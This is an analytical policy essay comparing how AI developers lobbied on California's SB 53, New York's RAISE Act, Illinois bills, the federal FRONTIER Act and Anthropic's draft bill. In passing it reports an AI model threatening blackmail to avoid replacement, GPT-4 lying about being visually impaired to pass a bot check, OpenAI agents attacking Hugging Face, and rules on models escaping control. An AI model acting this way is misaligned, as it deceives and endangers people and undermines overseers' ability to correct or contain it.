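A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

Legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

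They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any such theft, when the authorities might still have been able to prevent harm.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last of these amendments. It is the only frontier developer the committee lists by name on either side. The company wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors "already follow", so endorsing it required little sacrifice. But it also argued that without a law, competition could give companies growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic was therefore citing the fragility of voluntary programmes as a reason to legislate,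 the opposite of deflecting regulation.

Anthropic wanted developers to disclose more about their tests. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a kind of power that legislators had just taken away from the attorney general. It did not ask legislators to restore the audits.

It is not entirely clear that the law binds Anthropic. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts only three models above the law's computing threshold as of May 2026, all from OpenAI and xAI. But the count relies on outside estimates, and Anthropic has behaved as if the law applies to it. In December 2025 it became the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

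In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to harmonise its rules with those of other governments by treating a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company that operates in many places has a fair reason to want one set of paperwork. But agreements with the federal agency are voluntary, so the federal option would have let a developer replace a legal duty with a promise. SB 53 instead allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept federal rules or guidance that are at least as strict as the law's own requirements.

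OpenAI's subpoenas caused more anger than its letter. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed him and Encode for their private communications about the bill. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that supported the bill, also received a subpoena. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that the company wanted to know who was funding such groups. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

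Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk and money. It is less convincing for the requests for messages about SB 53, which had little to do with the lawsuit. The subpoenas are some evidence of how OpenAI treats people who want to regulate it, but they are not an example of using safety research to deflect regulation, since OpenAI was not citing any safety work.

Trade associations made the most detailed objections. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error". They also objected that a revenue threshold would miss dangerous models from small companies, a fair point that Newsom's working group had also made. But the 60-day correction period would have weakened the law's enforcement, and we would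 expect an industry trying to avoid regulation to ask for that.

The companies' own safety research helped make the case for SB 53. In discussing loss of control, the committee describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Opus 4. After learning that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, the model indicated that it would blackmail him. The committee also cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and claimed to be visually impaired when asked whether it was a bot.

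SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, so researchers can test for the behaviour without having to report each case they provoke. Legislators could hardly have written this provision without alignment research. That doesn't mean the research got the bill passed, and the committee acknowledges that experts disagree considerably about how dangerous such models are.

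### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed more between passage and signature. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she and the legislature had agreed to replace much of the text with language close to SB 53. Her office announced lower maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million.

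CSIS reports that the final text drops earlier versions' whistleblower protections and requirement to hire an outside evaluator. It also replaces a threshold based on training cost with SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. A well-funded company could therefore spend a billion dollars on training and escape the main duties until its revenue reached the threshold. Some changes made the law stricter. For example, it now covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100, and includes loss of control. Developers still have to report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California.

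We know less about who asked for these changes. CSIS mentions "fierce opposition" to the duty to hire an outside evaluator but doesn't name the companies behind it. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the audit requirement disappeared after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Much of the bargaining then happens in private and leaves fewer public letters than the debate over SB 1047 did.

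OpenAI later said that it had worked with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties, which doesn't rule out that it also asked for smaller penalties. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in June 2025 that his company had no official position on New York's RAISE Act, but he worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Industry pressure probably weakened the bill, but the public evidence doesn't show that any particular developer was responsible or that anyone cited safety research to weaken it.

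### The Illinois liability shield

OpenAI and Anthropic openly backed opposing bills in Illinois in 2026. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Under the bill, a developer could gain protection from liability for mass deaths by publishing a safety protocol.

The text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing what would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

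- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol and adhered to it before releasing the model.
- It published a transparency report when it released the model.

The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds and precautions, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could skip the documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it had already evaluated.

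SB 3444 would have given developers the most protection in the worst cases. Suppose a developer relies on a weak test for whether its model can help make a biological weapon. It describes the test in its protocol, runs it, publishes the result and releases the model, and a terrorist then uses the model to kill 150 people. If other developers had been using a much better test, a court might ordinarily find the developer negligent. Under SB 3444, the victims' families could not have held it liable, because negligence is neither intentional nor reckless. If the terrorist had instead killed 60 people, injured nobody else and done little property damage, the harm would have fallen below the bill's threshold and the families could have sued as usual.

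OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is the closest case on record of a company trading safety paperwork for legal protection. With SB 1047, we had to infer from letters how companies were using their voluntary work, but SB 3444 made the exchange explicit. Courts considering a claim under SB 1047 would have looked at the quality of the developer's protocol, whereas SB 3444 only required that the protocol cover certain subjects and that the developer follow it until release. OpenAI therefore supported using safety frameworks to remove the binding rules of ordinary negligence law in the cases where they would matter most.

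The bill would also have required little new work. A developer with a similar protocol could comply by agreeing to the EU's Code of Practice, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results. OpenAI had proposed the same two options to Newsom, though this doesn't prove that it wrote the bill. According to CSIS, both OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but these may not have met all the bill's conditions.

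OpenAI said it supported the bill because it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. A stronger argument for the exchange is that the threat of an enormous, unpredictable judgment could discourage a developer from releasing a useful model, and that a legal defence can reward companies for meeting a demanding standard. The defence in Colorado's original AI act depended on following a recognised framework. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, offered some legal protection to developers certified by a state-approved private body. In both cases the standard came from outside the company, whereas SB 3444 let the developer set its own.

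Both law professors whom Munis interviewed criticized the approach. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that for highly dangerous activities the law typically ignores the state of mind of whoever caused the harm, so protecting everything short of recklessness sets the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". Weil is a committed participant in the debate who has helped legislators draft bills that would increase developers' liability, but his description of the approach as near-total protection in exchange for a weak requirement matches the text.

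Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which would have given it the same protection as OpenAI, and called that protection a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Its opposition is consistent with its position on SB 1047, when it asked California to rely on liability instead of most enforcement before harm occurs. Accepting a shield from liability as well would have left very little to deter a careless developer. Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required a public safety and child protection plan and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children. Still, experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic probably gave up little by opposing it.

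The bill never left committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), so it didn't affect anyone's liability. It is strong evidence about how safety work is used, but it involves safety frameworks, not alignment research in the narrow sense. It also doesn't show why OpenAI adopted its framework more than two years earlier.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois instead passed SB 315, which both companies supported and Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the California and New York laws, with a new requirement for independent audits and a ban on local AI rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and the annual audits start a year later. Only the attorney general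 can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty would be about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The auditor checks whether a developer is following its own framework. If the framework promises a certain test for biological risks before each release, the auditor can find out whether the developer ran the test, but doesn't have to judge whether the test was any good. This check is limited but useful, because under SB 53 outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word that it is following its framework, and a company under commercial pressure could skip a test without anyone noticing. The value of the audits will also depend heavily on the auditors, whom the developers hire. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, proposed that AI auditors register with the state.

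Most of the technology industry's lobbyists fought SB 315, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI had opposed similar efforts earlier but endorsed SB 315 as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country.

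OpenAI may have changed its mind about regulation, especially after the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities and officials in Washington became more worried about safety. It may also have decided that some law was inevitable and that this one was tolerable. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that the House passed the bill unanimously and only five senators voted against it. A company gains little by fighting a bill that popular, so OpenAI's support is only weak evidence of sincerity.

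A third possibility is that OpenAI saw the state laws as a model for federal law. On 2 June it published a blueprint for a federal framework that, according to Khan (2026), would codify recent and pending state laws. OpenAI had already told Fortune that it hoped state laws would "inform a national framework". This could reflect a wish for real duties or an attempt to settle on the mildest version that several states have accepted, before any state passes a stricter one.

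A similar bill failed in Utah for reasons unrelated to any company's safety research. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House told the majority leader there in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed". The White House may have been responding to industry, but its letter is a more direct explanation for the bill's failure than anything developers had said about their voluntary safety work.

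### Massachusetts and the return to California

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed again in Massachusetts. Like SB 53, the state's S. 2630 would require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but not to use them. A stricter Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI over this stricter proposal.

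The Massachusetts proposal differs from the Illinois law in what outsiders would examine and how often. An Illinois auditor could approve a developer that faithfully followed a poor framework, but a Massachusetts evaluator would have to consider whether the model was dangerous. Massachusetts evaluators would also come three times a year, so they would miss fewer new models. The split suggests that the companies' agreement in Illinois covered outside checks on their paperwork, but not frequent outside judgements of their products. A developer could honestly object to the schedule, for instance if there were too few qualified evaluators to meet it. We would need to see what amendments each company requested before judging its sincerity.

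Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI asked California in September 2026 to toughen a state law it had once fought. The law is probably SB 53. If so, "fought" is stronger than Kwon's description of OpenAI as only commenting on the bill, and the Assembly's register does not list the company as an opponent.

This request counts in OpenAI's favour under the tests for sincere and deflective use. A company that wanted only to avoid binding rules would have no reason to ask for a stricter version of one already in force. But a company might ask for one to raise its rivals' costs, or to influence the federal law that would replace the state ones. Stan favours an explanation like the second. She sees who writes the rules as the constant in OpenAI's positions, and points out that its president helps fund a campaign for national rules that would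 override the states'.

### The positions compared

The table gives each developer's public position on the main bills. A dash means that the accounts discussed here record none.

| Developer | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 3444 (Illinois) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Evaluations every four months (Massachusetts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported | No official position at passage; worried about its breadth | Opposed | Supported | At odds with Google and OpenAI |
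| OpenAI | Sought changes | Says it worked with lawmakers to pass it | Supported | Supported | At odds with Anthropic |
| Google | – | – | – | – | At odds with Anthropic |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic's positions have been more consistent than OpenAI's. Anthropic supported both laws that formalised its existing practices and opposed the bill that would have shielded it from liability. Within a year, OpenAI asked California to accept other commitments in place of the state's rules, then supported a liability shield, then endorsed mandatory audits. Simple deflection explains the first two positions better than the third. A wish for one lenient national standard could explain all three, as could a sincere change of mind between April and the summer.

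Both companies were most willing to support laws that resembled what they already did. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. Voluntary frameworks didn't prevent state laws, but they seem to have provided much of those laws' content. A law that only copies the better companies' practices can still require real work from the others. CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

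The dashes don't mean that Google, Meta and xAI were neutral, since trade associations may have spoken for them. Anthropic and OpenAI attract most of the accusations of hypocrisy partly because they take public positions that critics can compare with their conduct.

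## What have companies sought from Congress?

A company can try to escape a state law without opposing regulation, by asking Congress for a weaker law that overrides it. Suppose a state requires independent tests of every frontier model, and Congress then passes a law that requires only a published safety plan. If the federal law bars states from requiring more, developers can stop the tests and only have to publish a plan. If it lets states require more, developers must do both.

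A federal ceiling on state law is also harder to undo than a voluntary programme. State legislators who regret relying on a company's promise can pass a law the following year, but if Congress has overridden them, they have to wait for Congress to change the law. A company's support for a federal law is therefore evidence of sincerity only if the duties the law adds outweigh the state duties it removes.

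### From a moratorium to a federal floor

President Trump's 2025 budget bill originally included the first attempt at preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with no federal safety rules in exchange. The Senate struck out the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to revive preemption in a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

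Dario Amodei of Anthropic had opposed the moratorium in a New York Times essay that June, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. He described an internal evaluation of Anthropic's newest model and asked Congress for transparency rules instead of a freeze on state laws. He cited safety research as a reason to legislate, which is the opposite of using it to deflect regulation.

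Some proposals would have loosened federal rules too. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, drafted a bill to waive federal regulations for companies while they tested AI products. Bloomberg Government's *Cruz AI Bill Takes Shape With Light-Touch Policy Backed by Tech* (2025) said that Meta, OpenAI and Amazon would probably benefit, and that the bill reflected leading technology companies' push for minimal interference.

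In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House still needed Congress to act. In March 2026, it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reports.

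In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws governing how developers build AI models. In return, frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, and that the audits and the freeze would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

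Few supporters of regulation liked the trade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court.

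Accounts differ on what the draft would have done to existing frontier laws. The Washington Examiner reported that it would not override them, while Trahan's office said that the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The sponsors then split the draft so that each committee could handle its own subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

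### The FRONTIER Act

The July text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance with that framework. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, must also retain a licensed independent evaluator.

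Unlike New York's $500 million threshold, the middle tier's low revenue requirement would cover a well-funded company that has sold little so far. But that company would not need a licensed evaluator until it had earned over $5 billion in three years, however much it spent on training.

An auditor, as in Illinois, checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The evaluator would go further and judge, at least every six months, whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can reliably measure those benefits or that risk, so two honest evaluators could disagree, but their disagreement would be about the danger itself rather than compliance with a framework.

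A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the evaluators, who would have to prove they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. This could correct the main weakness of California's SB 53, which lets developers choose their own risk thresholds.

The penalties are also higher than California's. Each day of a violation counts separately, so a 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. State attorneys general who opted in could sue to enforce the federal rules.

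In exchange, states would have lost the power to write their own rules on the same subjects. Under the July text, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that put "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause was aimed at, which suggests that the word "new" did not spare laws already in force. States would have kept child protection laws, as well as consumer and civil rights laws that applied to the companies using AI.

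Even a fairly strong federal law can therefore displace stronger state rules. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal calls for independent evaluations every four months. Under the July text, the largest developers could have gone as long as six months between evaluations, and Massachusetts could not have required more. Trahan's rewrite of 19 November turned the clause into floor preemption, under which the state could keep its four-month rule. Utah's HB 286, which died after the White House opposed it, would have conflicted with the July clause in the same way.

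### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed this to the news agency AFP and said the bill would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

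The draft put into legal language a framework that Anthropic had published in June. The framework would let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic wrote then that it was time to go "beyond transparency" to binding regulation, as Quartz (2026) reported.

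According to Baker Botts, the October draft would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. The table compares the draft's main clauses with those of the July FRONTIER Act.

| Clause | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
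| Causes that count | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; a model evading control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by Commerce, after proving independence | Registered with Commerce, without licences or standards |
| Warning of imminent risk | Evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours | The same |
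| Who can block a model | Commerce, by its own order | A federal judge in Washington, on Commerce's petition |
| Other federal officials | Can't restrict a model on these grounds | Can't suspend a model |
| Later rules | Commerce sets and updates minimum requirements | Almost none |
| State laws overridden | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | The same, plus state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

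Some objections to the draft, including the one about its harm threshold, apply to both bills. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the threshold came directly from California law, but added that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz, whose article reproduces Cimino's statement, argues that the events of the summer proved the threshold too high. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July but killed no one and did less than $1 billion of damage, so in his view a developer would not have had to report the attack.

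This is only partly right. The threshold governs when the government can block a model, and it is based on the risk of such harm, so the government can act before anyone dies. Incident reporting has separate triggers. FRONTIER requires developers to report any loss of control over a model, and Cimino said Anthropic had added a duty to report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems.

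Anthropic's draft would let a laboratory pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). FRONTIER has the same rule for its yearly audits.

The proposals differ in how they treat an evaluator who is too lenient. FRONTIER would require Commerce to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out, in a comment quoted by Hashim, that they would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A careful evaluator would lose customers even without bribery.

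### Who should be able to stop a model

The two bills differ most on emergencies. Suppose the Commerce Department learns on a Monday that a developer will publish the weights of a dangerous model the next day. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order, effective as soon as the developer received it. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge by Tuesday. If it failed, winning the case a week later would do little good, because other people would already have copies of the model.

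The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complains that the draft doesn't also require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. Judges might do so anyway, but a developer's lawyers could argue that the omission makes that harm irrelevant.

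FRONTIER has the opposite problem. The Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, and no court could review the order in that time except on constitutional grounds. A developer could request a hearing, but the Secretary would also decide its outcome. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A judge would review it, but could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

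Anthropic has reasons to worry about the government's power to halt a model. According to The Straits Times, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Cimino wrote that the power "should be guarded against abuse", but that the standard should not be so high that the government could never use it. He compared the draft to how the government handles urgent workplace hazards, where officials also go to court.

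Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but rejects the comparison, because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He would let the government stop a model first and let the developer challenge the order quickly in court. That would meet most of Anthropic's legitimate concern, since losing some days of revenue to a wrongful suspension is less serious than wrongly releasing a model that can't be recalled.

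### Whether the draft is evidence of deflection

Critics saw business interests behind the draft. Hashim found it much weaker than FRONTIER. In his first article on the leak, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that the government would fail to enforce rules against everyone. Calvin thought passing the bill would leave the public less protected than under existing law.

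Bullock partly defended the bill, calling it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and saying it went further than other frontier developers' proposals. It improved on FRONTIER by employing evaluators continuously and giving them better access to information. Hashim also credits it with good provisions on security and the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. But Bullock thought a bill proposed in October should go further than one introduced in July, because that summer's incidents had made safety more popular with politicians.

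Bullock offers distrust of the executive branch as an innocent explanation for the draft. It accounts for Anthropic's wish to have a judge approve any suspension, and perhaps for how little power the company gave Commerce to write rules. But it doesn't explain why the company would stop states from suspending a model, because someone who fears that a president will misuse federal power, or refuse to use it, has a reason to leave the states with more power.

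Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to a report that Mowshowitz quotes. Calvin reads Anthropic's draft as barring state courts from granting such an order. A company could reasonably object to fifty courts each halting models by their own standards, but the federal power that replaces theirs should then be easy to use in an emergency.

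The draft's override of state laws also conflicts with Anthropic's own conditions. In June the company wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Its framework set a higher standard, asking Congress not to override state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state laws, such as on reporting deadlines.

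It also doesn't fit Anthropic's conduct in Massachusetts. When the state Senate passed its evaluation rule, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez wrote that the bill "raises the bar on AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The federal draft would have overridden state laws on third-party evaluation, including the Massachusetts one.

Cimino responded to some of this. He called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said Anthropic would soon propose requirements for independent evaluators, but was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", where a developer looks for the most lenient evaluator, and what stricter incident reporting would involve. He said some ideas in Amodei's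 September essay on slowing AI development were too new to turn into legislation.

Cimino said the bill includes preemption because some members of Congress won't vote for regulation unless it also constrains the states. This is probably true, since the sponsors of FRONTIER made a similar bargain. But people drafting an opening offer usually ask for more than they expect to get, and Mowshowitz asks why a company that wanted strong rules would open with a compromise. The revised text will be better evidence than the promises. If it licenses evaluators and lets stricter state laws stand, the leaked version will look more like poor drafting by a worried company. The critics' explanation becomes more likely if only the wording changes.

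Even if the critics' account is accurate, it is weak evidence that Anthropic used alignment research to deflect regulation. Nobody has produced a letter or memo in which Anthropic told Congress that its research made stricter rules unnecessary. The company's reputation for safety may have mattered more. Hashim says a big part of Anthropic's strategy has been to lead on AI so that it gains influence in Washington and can press for adequate rules. A member of Congress who thinks of Anthropic as the safety company might assume its draft is the strictest that anyone serious would want, and not look for a stricter one.

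Anthropic may also have influenced a bill in the Senate. Cruz said he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, on legislation about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Semafor reported that frontier developers and advocacy groups were commenting on the unpublished text. Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, whose unnamed sources said that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. We don't know whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill, so we can't count this for or against the company.

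### OpenAI's call for national rules

Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI asked for less over the next two years. The federal bills that Jason Kwon endorsed in his 2024 letter would have put no comparable duties on the company, and in 2025 it asked California to accept a voluntary federal agreement instead of compliance with state law. By June 2026 it was proposing a federal framework modelled on state laws, and that September it called for mandatory national safety rules.

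The September position removes the most obvious objection to Kwon's letter, that OpenAI preferred federal regulation only while none existed. OpenAI adopted the position after several states had passed laws and its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it may have concluded that the danger was greater than it had thought, or that it could no longer avoid binding rules and should help write them.

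OpenAI's position in Massachusetts gives some idea of the federal rules it has in mind. According to PYMNTS, the company's policy executives objected to the state Senate's language and asked the state to consider a requirement like Illinois's instead. A national law on the Illinois model would impose a real duty, but if it also set a ceiling on state rules, no state could require more.

A company's position on floor preemption, which would set federal minimums that states could exceed, could therefore show whether it wants national rules because it fears a catastrophe or mainly to escape state regulation. Those motives have been hard to tell apart at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A federal floor would satisfy a company with the first motive but offer very little to one with the second. The test isn't perfect, because a sincere company may also dislike complying with several sets of rules, and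 conflicting deadlines and forms take time that its safety staff could spend on tests. But Congress could reduce that burden by standardising the paperwork while leaving the states free to require more.

### Meta, Google and the trade groups

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members have included Google and Meta, has argued for preemption on economic grounds. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

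The estimate has nothing to do with safety research. The association's president, Matt Schruers, came closer when he warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" might invite legal challenges. But CCIA argues that regulation is expensive and inconsistent. It counted 1,134 AI bills that states introduced in 2025, 131 of which they enacted. An industry with these arguments may not need to mention its voluntary safety work, which weakens the claim that such work is what keeps federal rules away.

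CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. In July, CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of FRONTIER, though that doesn't show it opposed FRONTIER. We also can't infer from an association's position what each member would accept. Google and Meta, for example, may disagree about open models.

The industry agrees to some extent on modest rules. Saxena reported in September that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft would both have overridden state law on disclosure and auditing, so agreement on these subjects does not settle how strict the rules should be or who may tighten them.

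### Election spending

Companies and their executives have also tried to influence who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments. It campaigns for a single national framework in place of state AI laws. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

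Brockman gives his own money, so his donations are better evidence of what he wants than of OpenAI's policy. His colleagues could reject his political views. But he has a large financial interest in the company, and OpenAI can benefit from the campaign without paying for it or defending it.

Anthropic and Meta have both spent company money on politics. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. According to a post by the reporter Teddy Schleifer that Mowshowitz quotes, Meta put $65 million into politics and then withdrew $25 million. Mowshowitz takes the withdrawal as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground, but Meta might equally have decided that it had enough money in the races it cared about.

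Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York. Bores had written the RAISE Act, which would bind frontier developers, so spending against him resembles opposing the act itself. It could also deter other legislators from sponsoring similar bills for fear of facing similar spending, and this could prevent a law without anyone citing safety research.

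Political spending is weak evidence of a company's motives. A company can't get the money back after an election, but the sums are small for the companies concerned. Anthropic's $20 million is about 1/75,000 of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which, according to Hot Air, it went public. A company that expected to gain even slightly from friendlier legislators could afford that much whatever its motives.

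Anthropic's donation to Public First Action is better evidence of support for regulation than a press release, because it helps elect people whom Anthropic can't control afterwards. A legislator who wins with the group's help may vote for a stricter bill than the company's own draft. Someone who suspects Anthropic of using regulation to entrench itself can answer that it expects to comply with the resulting rules more easily than its rivals. Donations from Meta or Andreessen Horowitz show a preference for fewer state laws, but they don't show whether the donors think AI is safe or simply expect state laws to cost them money.

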